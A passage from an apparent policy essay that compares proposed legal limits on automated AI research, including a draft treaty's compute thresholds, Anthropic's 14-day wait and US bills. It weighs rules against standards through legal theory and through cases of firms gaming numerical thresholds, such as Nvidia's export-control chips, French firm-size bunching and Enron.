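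*Article IV* would require states to ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. The limit for post-training, in which developers refine an already trained model, would be 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to be reported to the ISIA in advance, with all the training code and an estimate of the total computation. Runs below 10²² would need no approval. They would fall within a safe harbour, meaning that the law declares them permitted whatever its broader tests might imply.

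A thousand chips that each carry out 400 trillion operations a second would leave the safe harbour after about seven hours and reach the 10²⁴ limit after 29 days. They would need more than nine months to reach the 10²⁵ operations in the American bill.

The ISIA has a lot of discretion over runs in the middle band. It can refuse a run if its staff don't get enough access to the data, and it can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. If it does not respond within 30 days, the developer has approval by default, but the ISIA can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. A state's only remedy in the article is to appeal against "excessive delays" to the agency's director or its Executive Council. The council can also vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical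 technology, and an exemption may allow runs above the limit.

These limits restrict automated research indirectly, by limiting the models that can do it and the experiments they can run. None of them measures how much research AI does. A fixed limit also allows more capable models over time, because algorithms improve. Anthropic's policy assumes that in a normal year, better algorithms make the same computing power three times as effective. After two such years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ when the treaty was signed, which almost cancels the difference between MIRI's limit and the American one. Article III allows the ISIA's Technical Secretariat to lower the limit to compensate.

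*Article VIII* addresses this by restricting the research itself. It has five categories:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- training methods that work across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
- research into forms of AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
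- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

Article VIII applies equally to research by people and by machines, so nobody would have to measure AI's share of the work or decide whether a human had really supervised it. It would also restrict a lot of work that scientists do by hand, including most attempts to make AI cheaper. A treaty aimed only at automated research could leave that work alone, but its inspectors would face the measurement problems that Article VIII avoids.

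The list still needs interpretation. It covers improvements that "would" make models more capable, but researchers usually run experiments to find out whether an idea works. In the contest METR studied, most of the effort went into ideas that failed. If the definition excludes failed ideas, a laboratory could start almost any experiment and learn only afterwards whether it had been legal. The workable reading is that the article covers research aimed at such improvements, but then someone has to judge the researchers' aims.

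That job goes to a Research Controls division inside the ISIA, to which every state sends a representative. The division classifies each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. States must monitor Controlled research and make it available for review. They must not conduct Banned research or assist it, including by funding, teaching or publishing it, and must prevent anyone in their territory from conducting it. The list is broad, but the division could put minor improvements in the Controlled tier instead of banning them. Unlike Article IV, though, Article VIII has no level at which a researcher is free of oversight.

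The division can interpret the categories and modify them, at the request of a state, an organisation or an individual researcher, or because conditions have changed. It could therefore tell a laboratory that a project was outside the list, then change the list a month later to include it. The article also allows the Technical Secretariat to modify the same definitions under the procedure in Article III. It does not make clear whether the division must follow that procedure too, and a state that lost a vote would have reason to argue that it must.

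Neither article sends disputes to a court. A researcher who is unsure about a project can ask the division, and Article IV allows appeals over delay. Article VIII provides no appeal for a state that thinks the division has misread the list. Neither article sets penalties for companies, so each government would have to enforce the bans through its own law, and governments would need some way to check on one another.

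### The speed limit

Amodei wrote in September that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement (RSI) "very carefully, if at all", and proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He said that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In November, he outlined five principles for American legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent "full" RSI, which would require companies to wait before using a new model to improve later ones. The law would set this wait at 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

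Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

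The fourteen-day wait is as clear as a speed limit of 55 mph, but the terms that determine when it applies are not. Anthropic has to decide which models advance the frontier and when training has finished, which is not obvious if it keeps refining a model for weeks. Because the pledge depends on what the research is "aimed at", safety research can go ahead during the wait even if it also speeds up training, as in case D. The work on a cheaper product in case E can go ahead too. Exempting safety research is sensible if the purpose is to give safety a head start, but it also gives researchers a reason to describe borderline projects as safety work.

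A company can also keep using its older models while it waits. Suppose a new model would let its researchers work 50% faster than the previous one. During a 14-day wait, they would do work that would take a little over nine days with the new model, so the company would lose less than five days. A 90-day wait would set it back 30 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same waits would set it back 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore delays companies more when progress is accelerating sharply, which is when its supporters most want it to.

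Häggström finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic's models might take six more generations to reach the dangerous stage once RSI takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. These objections concern the length of the wait and the fact that it covers only one company. They would apply less to a wait of several years that bound everyone, but such a wait would effectively be a pause.

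Anthropic judges its own compliance with the pledge. It can end the experiment when it chooses and faces no penalty for breaking the pledge. It has agreed to give outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, so that they can verify its commitments and report incidents. These evaluators could tell the public that the company had used a model on day ten, but they could not stop the company from doing so.

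In a law, Amodei would also keep a standard of reasonable care alongside the fixed rules. He argues that companies that fail to take such care should remain liable for harm, even if they have complied with AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses this argument. A company that waited the full 90 days and then used an obviously dangerous model for its own research would have obeyed the rule, but it could still lose a lawsuit if somebody was hurt.

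### Comparing the texts

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who decides | Penalty | Who can change the terms | Rule or standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill, first precursor | Systems able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | Courts and a new department | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Congress; the department can add detail | Standard |
| Sanders-Casar bill, pause | Work on systems trained on 10²⁵ operations or more | Courts and a new department | As above | Congress | Rule, with a standard for when it ends |
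| Casar's "skinny bill" | RSI | Open | Open | Congress | Standard, if it borrows the Act's wording |
| Khanna's bill | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own controls | A new licensing agency | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying without authorisation | Congress; the agency can approve exceptions | Standard, with rule-like offences |
| MIRI draft, Article IV | Training above 10²⁴ operations; post-training above 10²³ | The ISIA | National law | Technical Secretariat; council for exemptions | Rule, with discretion below the limit |
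| MIRI draft, Article VIII | Five kinds of research, by people or AI | Research Controls division | National law | The division or Technical Secretariat | List that officials can revise |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Anthropic | None | Anthropic | Fixed period, with standards for what it covers |

The first precursor in the Sanders-Casar bill and the limits in Article IV are furthest apart in form, as overnight tuning (case B) shows. Under the bill, a court would ask whether the agents that ran the thousand experiments have the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If they do, the laboratory would be breaking the law even if the agents had run no experiments. A simple script that ran the same experiments would probably be legal.

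Article IV applies to the experiments, whether or not agents run them. If each experiment uses 2 × 10²¹ operations, it is well inside the safe harbour and the laboratory needs nobody's permission. Together, the thousand experiments use 2 × 10²⁴, twice the limit for a single run. Whether Article IV allows a night's tuning therefore depends on whether it counts as one training run or a thousand. The article gives no test for this, so even with a numerical rule, someone has to decide what to count.

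In case C, the new algorithm, Article IV would allow the work if the agents tested their idea on small models. Merging the code takes almost no computation, and the laboratory could then use the algorithm to train a better model within the same limit. Only Article VIII would stop it. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a prosecutor would have a very clear case, because the agents can invent and test a training algorithm. The laboratory's best defence would be that a human approved the merge, so the process was not automated. That defence might succeed if the charge relied on the word "automate", but not if it relied on "greatly accelerate".

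## When does legal theory favour a rule, and when a standard?

Economists who study rules and standards compare what each costs to write and apply, and how people behave when they are unsure what the law allows. Other scholars ask why anyone should follow a rule when it gives a bad result, and whether precise wording makes the law predictable. Most of this work concerns speeding, accidents, pollution and tax, where many people do similar things and governments can usually correct a mistake. A ban on automated AI research would bind a few companies and cover technology that changes within months, and some mistakes might be permanent.

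### The cost of writing and applying a law

In Kaplow's analysis, legislators who write a rule work out once what the law should forbid, but under a standard, every lawyer who gives advice and every court that decides a case has to do some of that work again. Rules therefore usually cost more to write but less to apply than standards. If many people do much the same thing, a rule is cheaper overall. If a situation is rare, or every case is different, legislators who write a rule spend money on questions that may never come up.

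A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose a rule costs 40 units to draft, because legislators must study the technology and test their definitions, and a standard costs 4. Each case then costs 0.2 under the rule and 2 under the standard, whether the "case" is a lawsuit or a request for legal advice. For *n* cases the totals are:

rule = 40 + 0.2*n*

standard = 4 + 2*n*

The totals are equal at 20 cases, and after that the rule is cheaper. If the technology changes so fast that legislators must redraft the rule every year for three years, drafting costs 120, and the rule becomes cheaper only after about 64 cases.

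For a research ban, the answer depends heavily on what counts as a case, because a law that binds very few companies can still apply to a great many decisions. Suppose the law covers six companies and a regulator reviews each once a year. Over three years there are 18 cases, which cost 40 units under the standard and almost 124 under the redrafted rule. But if each company needs legal advice on 50 projects a year, there are 900 cases, which cost 1,804 units under the standard and 300 under the rule.

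Precedent can make a standard cheaper to use over time, a subject Kaplow (1997) returns to in *General Characteristics of Rules*. If the first ten decisions clarify the law enough to cut the cost of each later case from 2 units to 0.5, a rule that legislators draft only once does not become cheaper than the standard until the 70th case. Precedent lowers costs this way only if later cases resemble earlier ones. A ruling on how this year's agents may tune a model's settings might not help much with next year's agents.

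Errors also have a cost. If the rule's mistakes cost one unit more per case than the standard's, the break-even point rises from 20 cases to 45, or to 145 with yearly redrafting. If they cost 1.8 units more, the rule never breaks even. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, the other costs hardly matter. If a disaster would cost a million units, lowering its probability by one in ten thousand is worth 100 units, nearly as much as three years of redrafting. Legislators who believed such figures should ignore drafting costs and pick whichever form leads to fewer grave mistakes, though the cost comparison doesn't show which form that is.

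Kaplow notes that rules don't necessarily lead to more mistakes than standards. Legislators could write into a rule every fact that a court would later consider, if they knew those facts in advance. They know most of them when setting a speed limit, but not when regulating automated research. Specialists don't know them either, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic's speed-up showed.

Kaplow expects people to follow a rule more closely than a standard because legal advice about a rule is cheaper. This advantage is smaller for AI companies, which can afford excellent lawyers, but even those lawyers can only guess how a future court would read "greatly accelerate".

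### How people respond to an uncertain line

A vague law can lead companies to be too careful or to ignore it, as Craswell and Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Their earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the mathematics. Uncertainty gives a company some chance of escaping punishment for harmful conduct, which encourages it to take more risk. But each extra bit of caution also lowers the chance of punishment, which encourages it to be more careful.

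Suppose a laboratory can run up to 75 agent-led projects, each worth $10 million to it, and society would be best off if it stopped at 50. If the law clearly sets the limit at 50 and the fine for exceeding it is $400 million, the laboratory stops there, because the other 25 projects would earn it only $250 million.

Now suppose the law forbids "excessive" automation, and the laboratory thinks a court is equally likely to set the limit at any number from 40 to 60. Each project after the 40th raises the chance of a fine by five percentage points, which adds $20 million in expected fines for a gain of $10 million. The laboratory therefore stops at 40 and gives up ten worthwhile projects. If it thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, each project adds only one percentage point, or $4 million, so it runs all 75. The fine and the average guess about the limit are the same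 in both cases.

If the range were 40 to 60, a fine of $200 million would exactly offset the gain from each extra project. With the wider range, the fine would have to be $1 billion. Economists traditionally advised legislators to set fines by dividing the harm by the chance of punishment. In the working paper's analysis of fixed fines, that advice is right only when people have two options, such as committing a murder or not. When they can do more or less of something, the fine should equal the harm from one more step, divided by how much that step raises the chance of punishment. Craswell (1999) later compared several ways of setting penalties in *Deterrence and Damages* and found that the traditional formula often fails.

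Many laws make offenders pay for the harm they cause instead of a fixed fine. For these, Calfee and Craswell derive a condition. At the level of risk that is best for society, a company will want to take more risk if

(1 − *F*) × *L*′ > *F*′ × *L*

and less if the inequality is reversed. *L* is the expected harm and *F* is the chance that a court finds the company liable. *L*′ and *F*′ are the amounts by which one more step of risk raises each of them. The left side is the added harm that the company expects to get away with. The right side is the added chance of having to pay for all the harm.

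Calfee and Craswell show that even if courts err equally often in both directions, companies generally will not behave correctly on average. In their example, which concerns the risk of accidents, companies usually become too careful, but they tend to be too careless when the right level of risk is very close to zero. Supporters of a research ban want the risk of catastrophe to be about as close to zero as possible, so this exception may be the relevant case.

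People who dislike risk are more careful than the basic model predicts, and an executive who faces 20 years in prison under the Sanders-Casar bill is probably one of them. The model also holds only if offenders can pay for the harm they cause. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to order payment. A penalty could therefore deter research that risks such a catastrophe only if it applied to the research itself, before any harm.

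### Why a rule must sometimes give the wrong answer

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave a well-known account of what it means to follow a rule in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). One of his examples is a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the customers. The ban also keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog that would annoy nobody. If the doorman lets in every dog he expects to behave, he has stopped applying the ban and started judging which dogs are a nuisance. A rule makes a difference only when people follow it in cases where they would have decided otherwise by considering its purpose directly, and in some of those cases the rule will give the wrong result.

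Schauer thought there could still be good reasons to follow a rule when it gives a bad result in a particular case. Rules let people plan, and they save time. They also limit the damage that a biased, ignorant or hurried decision-maker can do. A doorman who likes dogs may overestimate how well they will behave, so the restaurant might do better to ban dogs, even if the ban occasionally makes no sense.

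That last reason applies strongly to AI companies, which have a large financial interest in believing that their next project is safe. Suppose a law bans agents from working on training methods, and a laboratory reasonably asks for an exemption for the block of code in case A because it only corrects a typing error. If the regulator grants it, the laboratory will make the same argument for the overnight tuning in case B, and the regulator will soon be judging every project on its merits, using information that the laboratory supplies. To keep the benefits of the rule, the regulator would have to refuse some requests that deserve approval.

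The possibility of irreversible harm makes that easier to accept. A laboratory can usually run a wrongly forbidden experiment a year later, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Still, some patients might die waiting for a cure. The possibility of irreversible harm also supports only a broad rule, not rules in general. A regulator who followed a list of forbidden research would have to allow the cheaper product in case E, even if it turned out to be dangerous.

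### Whether precise words make the law more certain

Kaplow and Schauer both count predictability as an advantage of rules. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite disputed this for conduct that is complex and changing and involves large economic interests. He argued that principles, his term for broad binding statements close to what other writers call standards, give more certainty in such cases. He agreed that precise rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and not much money is at stake.

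His argument is clearest in tax law. Legislators write a precise rule against a tax scheme, and the taxpayer's advisers change one detail of the scheme so that the rule no longer applies. Legislators add another rule for the new version, then an exception for honest businesses that the second rule catches by accident. After decades of this, each rule may be clear by itself, but nobody can say with confidence how a thousand of them apply to one transaction, and a wealthy company can exploit conflicts between them. A short principle against artificial schemes gives advisers fewer details to work around.

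Braithwaite drew partly on his research into nursing homes, where inspectors agreed more often about a few broad standards than about hundreds of detailed ones. He thought people apply a vague principle consistently only if they share an understanding of it, which they build by discussing cases with each other and with the firms they regulate.

The Australian Treasury adopted a similar idea for tax. Pinder, who worked in its tax design division, argues in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design* that laws written as principles can be simpler, more flexible and more certain than detailed drafting. He was describing his own department's method as it was being introduced, so his article is better evidence of the idea's appeal than of its success. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, however, describes broad rules against tax abuse as notoriously difficult to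 apply in common-law countries that have long relied on detailed tax codes. The United States is one of those countries, and lawyers trained on such codes may pick apart the wording of a broad principle as they would a detailed rule.

AI research meets all of Braithwaite's conditions for preferring principles. It is complex, it changes quickly, and the companies have huge sums at stake. A laboratory can also reorganise its work much faster than a manufacturer can rebuild a factory, so it can easily change the one detail that a rule depends on. But the disputes over Anthropic's own threshold showed that there is not yet a shared understanding of how to apply a principle, and without one a principle would not give the certainty that Braithwaite describes.

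### The case for crisp thresholds

Some campaigners would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, argues against this in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. She argues that a law that defines what it bans by the result can't be enforced until that result has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

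She wants legislators to ban precursors instead, and to define them by thresholds that are easy to check. Her illustrative examples are an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, to acquire resources on a large scale and to deceive people systematically. She would also impose strict liability, so that a company that crossed a threshold would be liable whatever it intended. Other laws already do something like this. Under European data protection law, a company can be fined for poor security even without an intentional breach, and American export law penalises a company that supplies restricted software without a licence, regardless of its intent.

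Hernandez also answers the common objection that courts use fuzzy definitions all the time. She writes that society survives if a court occasionally confuses murder with manslaughter, but it might not survive a similar mistake about AI. She expects companies to treat vague rules backed by fines as they treat tax law. She roughly estimates that multinationals legally do 80% of what tax law was meant to prevent, and an AI ban that companies avoided to that extent would fail.

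Her model is nuclear arms control, which she credits with precise limits such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These are weaker limits than she suggests. International inspectors use the two weights as guides to how much material could make a bomb, and states may legally hold more. The missile figures come from a voluntary agreement on exports. These examples do show that governments can agree on numbers for dangerous technology, but nobody can measure deception or research ability the way inspectors can weigh plutonium. The Sanders-Casar bill follows half of her advice, because it bans precursors but defines the AI research precursor vaguely.

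Strict liability would also punish a company that discovered a forbidden ability only after training. Legislators could avoid this by regulating something companies know beforehand, such as training compute. Hernandez expects legislators to do this and companies to design around the rule.

Her tax example can also support a standard. Multinationals avoid tax largely by staying just inside precise limits, with audited books to prove it. A tax authority can sometimes deter them better by leaving the limit unclear, because a company that doesn't know how aggressive a scheme must be before the authority challenges it may leave a safety margin. If the authority published an exact figure, the company would use up that margin. ACCA, an international accountancy body, acknowledges in *Certainty in tax* that uncertainty in a tax system can be deliberate and that governments may even encourage it.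 Pagone (2009), an Australian judge, writes in *Tax Uncertainty* that people should be able to predict when and how the state will take their money, though he has given up hope that tax law will ever be certain.

In Craswell and Calfee's analysis, this kind of ambiguity would work when the range of possible limits is narrow. In the earlier example, it made the laboratory more careful when the possible limits ran from 40 to 60, and less careful when they ran from 0 to 100. A research ban with no history of enforcement would probably start closer to the wide range. Ambiguity also causes a company that reads the law cautiously to lose ground to bolder rivals, and the company may decide to give up its caution to keep up. And a tax authority that waits too long can still claim the unpaid tax with interest, but there is no similar remedy once a dangerous model has escaped control.

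### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start regulating the most advanced AI mainly through broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies comply. Regulators should also build up their own expertise and, over time, replace more of the principles with specific rules. Some requirements could be rules from the start.

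They base this advice on seven assumptions, and say that governments might need more rules if these are wrong. Several still look right for automated research at the end of 2026. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, safety practices are immature, and regulators have little expertise or inside information. Companies can also cope with legal uncertainty, at least in that they can pay for advice.

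But the chapter concerns safety measures that companies must take, and its reasoning applies less well to a ban. It assumes that companies are best placed to invent better safety practices, which is a good reason to tell a company to keep its models secure and let it work out how. A company told not to automate its research has much less to invent, apart from ways around the ban. Schuett and colleagues also assume that companies' incentives differ from the public interest, which is why they want close supervision. But under a principle, the company is the first to interpret the law, and here it would be interpreting a ban on what may be its most valuable work.

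Another assumption is that regulators are better at assessing what a company does than at writing detailed rules. METR's work at Anthropic gives this some support. At the same staffing level, a regulator could assess six companies at once with only about 15 people. Finding people with the right skills and getting them access to the companies' records would be harder than paying them. Even then, a company could contest the regulator's estimate in court.

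The history of other industries does not settle whether rules or principles should come first. American laboratories that handle dangerous microbes follow detailed rules for each level of danger, including where to put handwashing sinks. Nuclear regulators in the United States started with detailed rules and later moved towards principles, the reverse of what Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI.

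### Where the theories pull apart

If a ban covers only a few companies, a standard may be cheap for the reasons Kaplow gives, but few court decisions will clarify it. Six companies might produce one contested ruling a year, about technology that is out of date by the time the court decides. The companies' guesses about the limit could then stay as far apart as in the example where the laboratory ran all 75 projects. Braithwaite's approach offers a substitute for precedent, because a regulator can meet with six companies every month, which would be impossible with millions of drivers. That would work only if the companies wanted to settle what the law means, and a company that profits from the doubt might not.

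There is more agreement about fast change. The cost of redrafting rules (Kaplow), the loopholes in them (Braithwaite) and the immaturity of safety practices (Schuett and colleagues) are all reasons to avoid detailed rules at first. Hernandez's thresholds would need regular revision. But a standard can also go out of date, even if its wording stays the same. If every laboratory doubles its speed by 2028, a further increase that would have seemed large in 2026 may look normal to a judge, and the ban will have become weaker without a vote in Congress.

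The theories differ most over irreversible harm. Precedent, discussion between regulators and companies, and a gradual move from principles to rules all rely on learning from experience, which works only if society survives the early mistakes. Schauer's reasoning supports a broad rule that stops some harmless work, and Hernandez wants the line in place before anyone reaches it. Both would accept errors that a good judge could have avoided in exchange for that safety.

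An agency could also apply a standard before the research begins, by requiring companies to get approval, as Khanna's bill would. In Kaplow's terms, a licence gives the law its content in advance, one project at a time. Companies could no longer gamble on a later court ruling. The agency would still have to make the judgments that Schauer thought a rule could spare it, using information from the companies seeking approval. It would also have to decide quickly. The laboratory in case B could not start its thousand experiments overnight unless the agency had already approved them as a group.

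## How have firms responded to numerical lines?

The tax advisers Braithwaite describes change one detail of a scheme so that a rule no longer applies to it. Chip designers did much the same after October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of AI chips to China. This is the closest precedent for a research ban, because it involves the same industry and has already gone through several rounds of new rules and responses from firms.

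### AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, set two thresholds for chips in its 2022 rule. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, a chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second and also scored 4,800 or more for processing power. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The data rate mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, which constantly exchange results.

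The restrictions covered only chips that reached both numbers, so a designer could avoid them by lowering either one. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had disclosed in August 2022 that government restrictions put $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk, according to Fortune (2023). To keep selling there, it lowered the data rate and left the processing power almost unchanged. The new A800 ran at 400 gigabytes per second and the H800 at 300, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A spokesperson told the trade publication AI Business that the A800 "always meets the U.S. government's clear test for reduced export control". That was true, and both chips were legal. By late 2023 Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China, and SemiAnalysis judged their performance in real AI work nearly identical to that of the banned versions.

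BIS agreed that the chips were "nearly comparable" for training and rewrote the test in October 2023. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the new version dropped the data rate. A chip for data centres now needed a full licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its "performance density" was at least 5.92. Density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For chips somewhat below these lines, exporters to China had to notify BIS in advance. BIS said it had designed the density threshold to "preempt future workarounds".

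Density is harder to game than a data rate. An imaginary chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, so it needs a full licence. If the designer spreads the same circuits over 410 square millimetres, the density drops to 5.85 and the chip moves into the notification category. But at that level of performance, the category extends down to a density of 1.6. To drop below that, the chip would need an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres, and standard chip-making machines can print only about 860 square millimetres at once.

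Giving up some performance was easier. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 at which part of the notification category began. Nvidia also gave it faster memory than the banned H100 had. The rule didn't limit memory speed, which helps a company run a finished model for its customers. The US government required licences for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The government let sales resume a few months later.

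Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, had said that if companies redesigned a chip around a line, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But BIS took about eleven months to restrict the A800. Steinfeld explains in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that BIS has unusual freedom to act quickly, because Congress exempted most of its export rules from the public consultation that other agencies must hold. The delay had lasting effects. The Chinese company DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the 2023 rules took effect, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). If a regulator took eleven months to close a loophole in a research ban, a laboratory working at twice the normal pace could make almost two years of normal progress in the meantime.

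Companies also respond before a line takes effect. When businesses asked for more notice of new rules, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. If a research ban had a similar delay, laboratories could rush their most ambitious automated projects through before the deadline.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to judge applications case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this policy to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters may send China no more than half as many of a given chip as they ship to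 American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a company can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits.

These are sensible precautions against gaming, but they can't correct a line that is too high. AI Frontiers calculates that the cap could still allow as many as two million H200s, because it depends on American sales, not on how much computing power China already has. It proposes that Washington preserve a fixed ratio between the two countries' total computing power. That would require measuring China's total, and estimates of Chinese chip production differ. The US government estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

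Another weakness of case-by-case review is that companies can try to influence the reviewers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

The tightening concerned rented chips. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips can rent time on them in other countries, and firms such as Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia to serve such customers, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. CSET pointed out the gap in its 2023 explainer and expected officials to deal with it within a year, but they took almost three. Drafting accounted for only part of the delay. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November 2026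 rule, which a former official took as a sign that Commerce had resisted it.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Because an operator might divide its chips among several buildings to stay below this threshold, the rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggested that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves these companies from the rest. That may be ordinary caution, but it is also how an operator would keep each total below the threshold. Commerce took a blunter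 approach to resale, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be sent on to others.

The numerical lines still affected Chinese companies, even though Nvidia designed its chips around them. The companies bought chips with slower connections between them, and later chips that were themselves slower. AI Frontiers puts the American lead in total computing power at roughly ten to one, though export controls are only one cause of that lead.

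### Detecting gaming from the numbers

Nvidia announced what it was doing, but most firms don't, so economists look for "bunching", an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold. They count the firms at each size and fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, which gives an estimate of how many firms there would be at each size without the threshold. If the curve predicts 200 firms with 49 employees and records show 320, the excess is 120. There should also be fewer firms than the curve predicts just above the threshold, where the excess firms would otherwise have been.

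The best-known example comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. At that size a firm must, for instance, set up a works council and draw up a formal plan before large layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it dropped abruptly at 50, with more than twice as many firms reporting 49 employees as 50.

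Economists can estimate what the laws cost from the size of the pile of firms at 49 employees and the gap above it. Suppose the laws cost a firm €20,000 a year, and each employee after the 49th adds €2,000 to its profit. A firm that would otherwise have 55 employees stays at 49, because six more people would earn it only €12,000. A firm that would have 65 grows anyway. Few firms would have between 50 and 59 employees, and an economist could work backwards from that gap to the €20,000. Using a more elaborate version of this method, Garicano and his colleagues estimated that the French laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the cost to the whole economy at 3.4% of national income if wages didn't fully adjust and 1.3% if they did, with workers bearing most of it. These totals depend heavily on the economists' model, while the drop at 50 is visible in the raw counts of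 firms.

Bunching shows that firms responded to a threshold, but it doesn't show how they did so. A firm with 49 employees might have stopped hiring, split into two companies, or misreported its size. The drop in the number of firms at 50 employees is smaller in French payroll records than in tax records, which suggests that some firms under-reported their staff. In 2019 France softened the threshold, and many obligations now apply only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row. This makes hiring a fiftieth employee less costly, but it also gives firms several years without those obligations.

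A regulator couldn't use the method to compare half a dozen AI companies, because six data points are too few to show a distribution. But it could apply the method to training runs or experiments, since each company has thousands of them. A cluster of runs at 9.9 × 10²¹ operations, just inside the safe harbour in MIRI's draft treaty, would be good evidence that companies were splitting up larger runs. However, companies wouldn't have to report runs of that size, so inspectors wouldn't see the cluster. A treaty could fix this by requiring companies to keep a log of small runs, even those that need no permission.

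### Passing the test without serving its purpose

The French laws still had some effect, since large firms had to obey them. In the Enron and Volkswagen scandals, people passed a test by creating the condition it was supposed to detect, but only where that condition would be measured.

Enron, a Texan energy company, wanted to borrow money and hedge its investments without showing the debts and losses in its accounts. American accounting rules let a company leave a separate entity off its books if an independent investor controlled the entity, supplied at least 3% of its capital, and could really lose that money. An entity with $100 million could therefore get $97 million from other sources, often backed by Enron's own shares or promises, and still count as independent.

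William Powers later led an investigation for Enron's board, and his 2002 report describes how the company designed entities to meet the 3% requirement on paper. In one of the entities known as the Raptors, the outside investor was a partnership run by Enron's own finance chief. The partnership put in $30 million, and the entity paid it $41 million before beginning the hedging for which Enron had created it. The partnership had recovered its money with a profit, but on paper it still had a sufficient stake. The Raptors helped Enron overstate its earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

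Enron didn't always meet even the formal test. Another entity, Chewco, failed it because Enron's side had put up cash to protect part of the supposed outside investment. When Enron corrected this in November 2001, weeks before it filed for bankruptcy, it had to add $628 million to its reported debt for the previous year.

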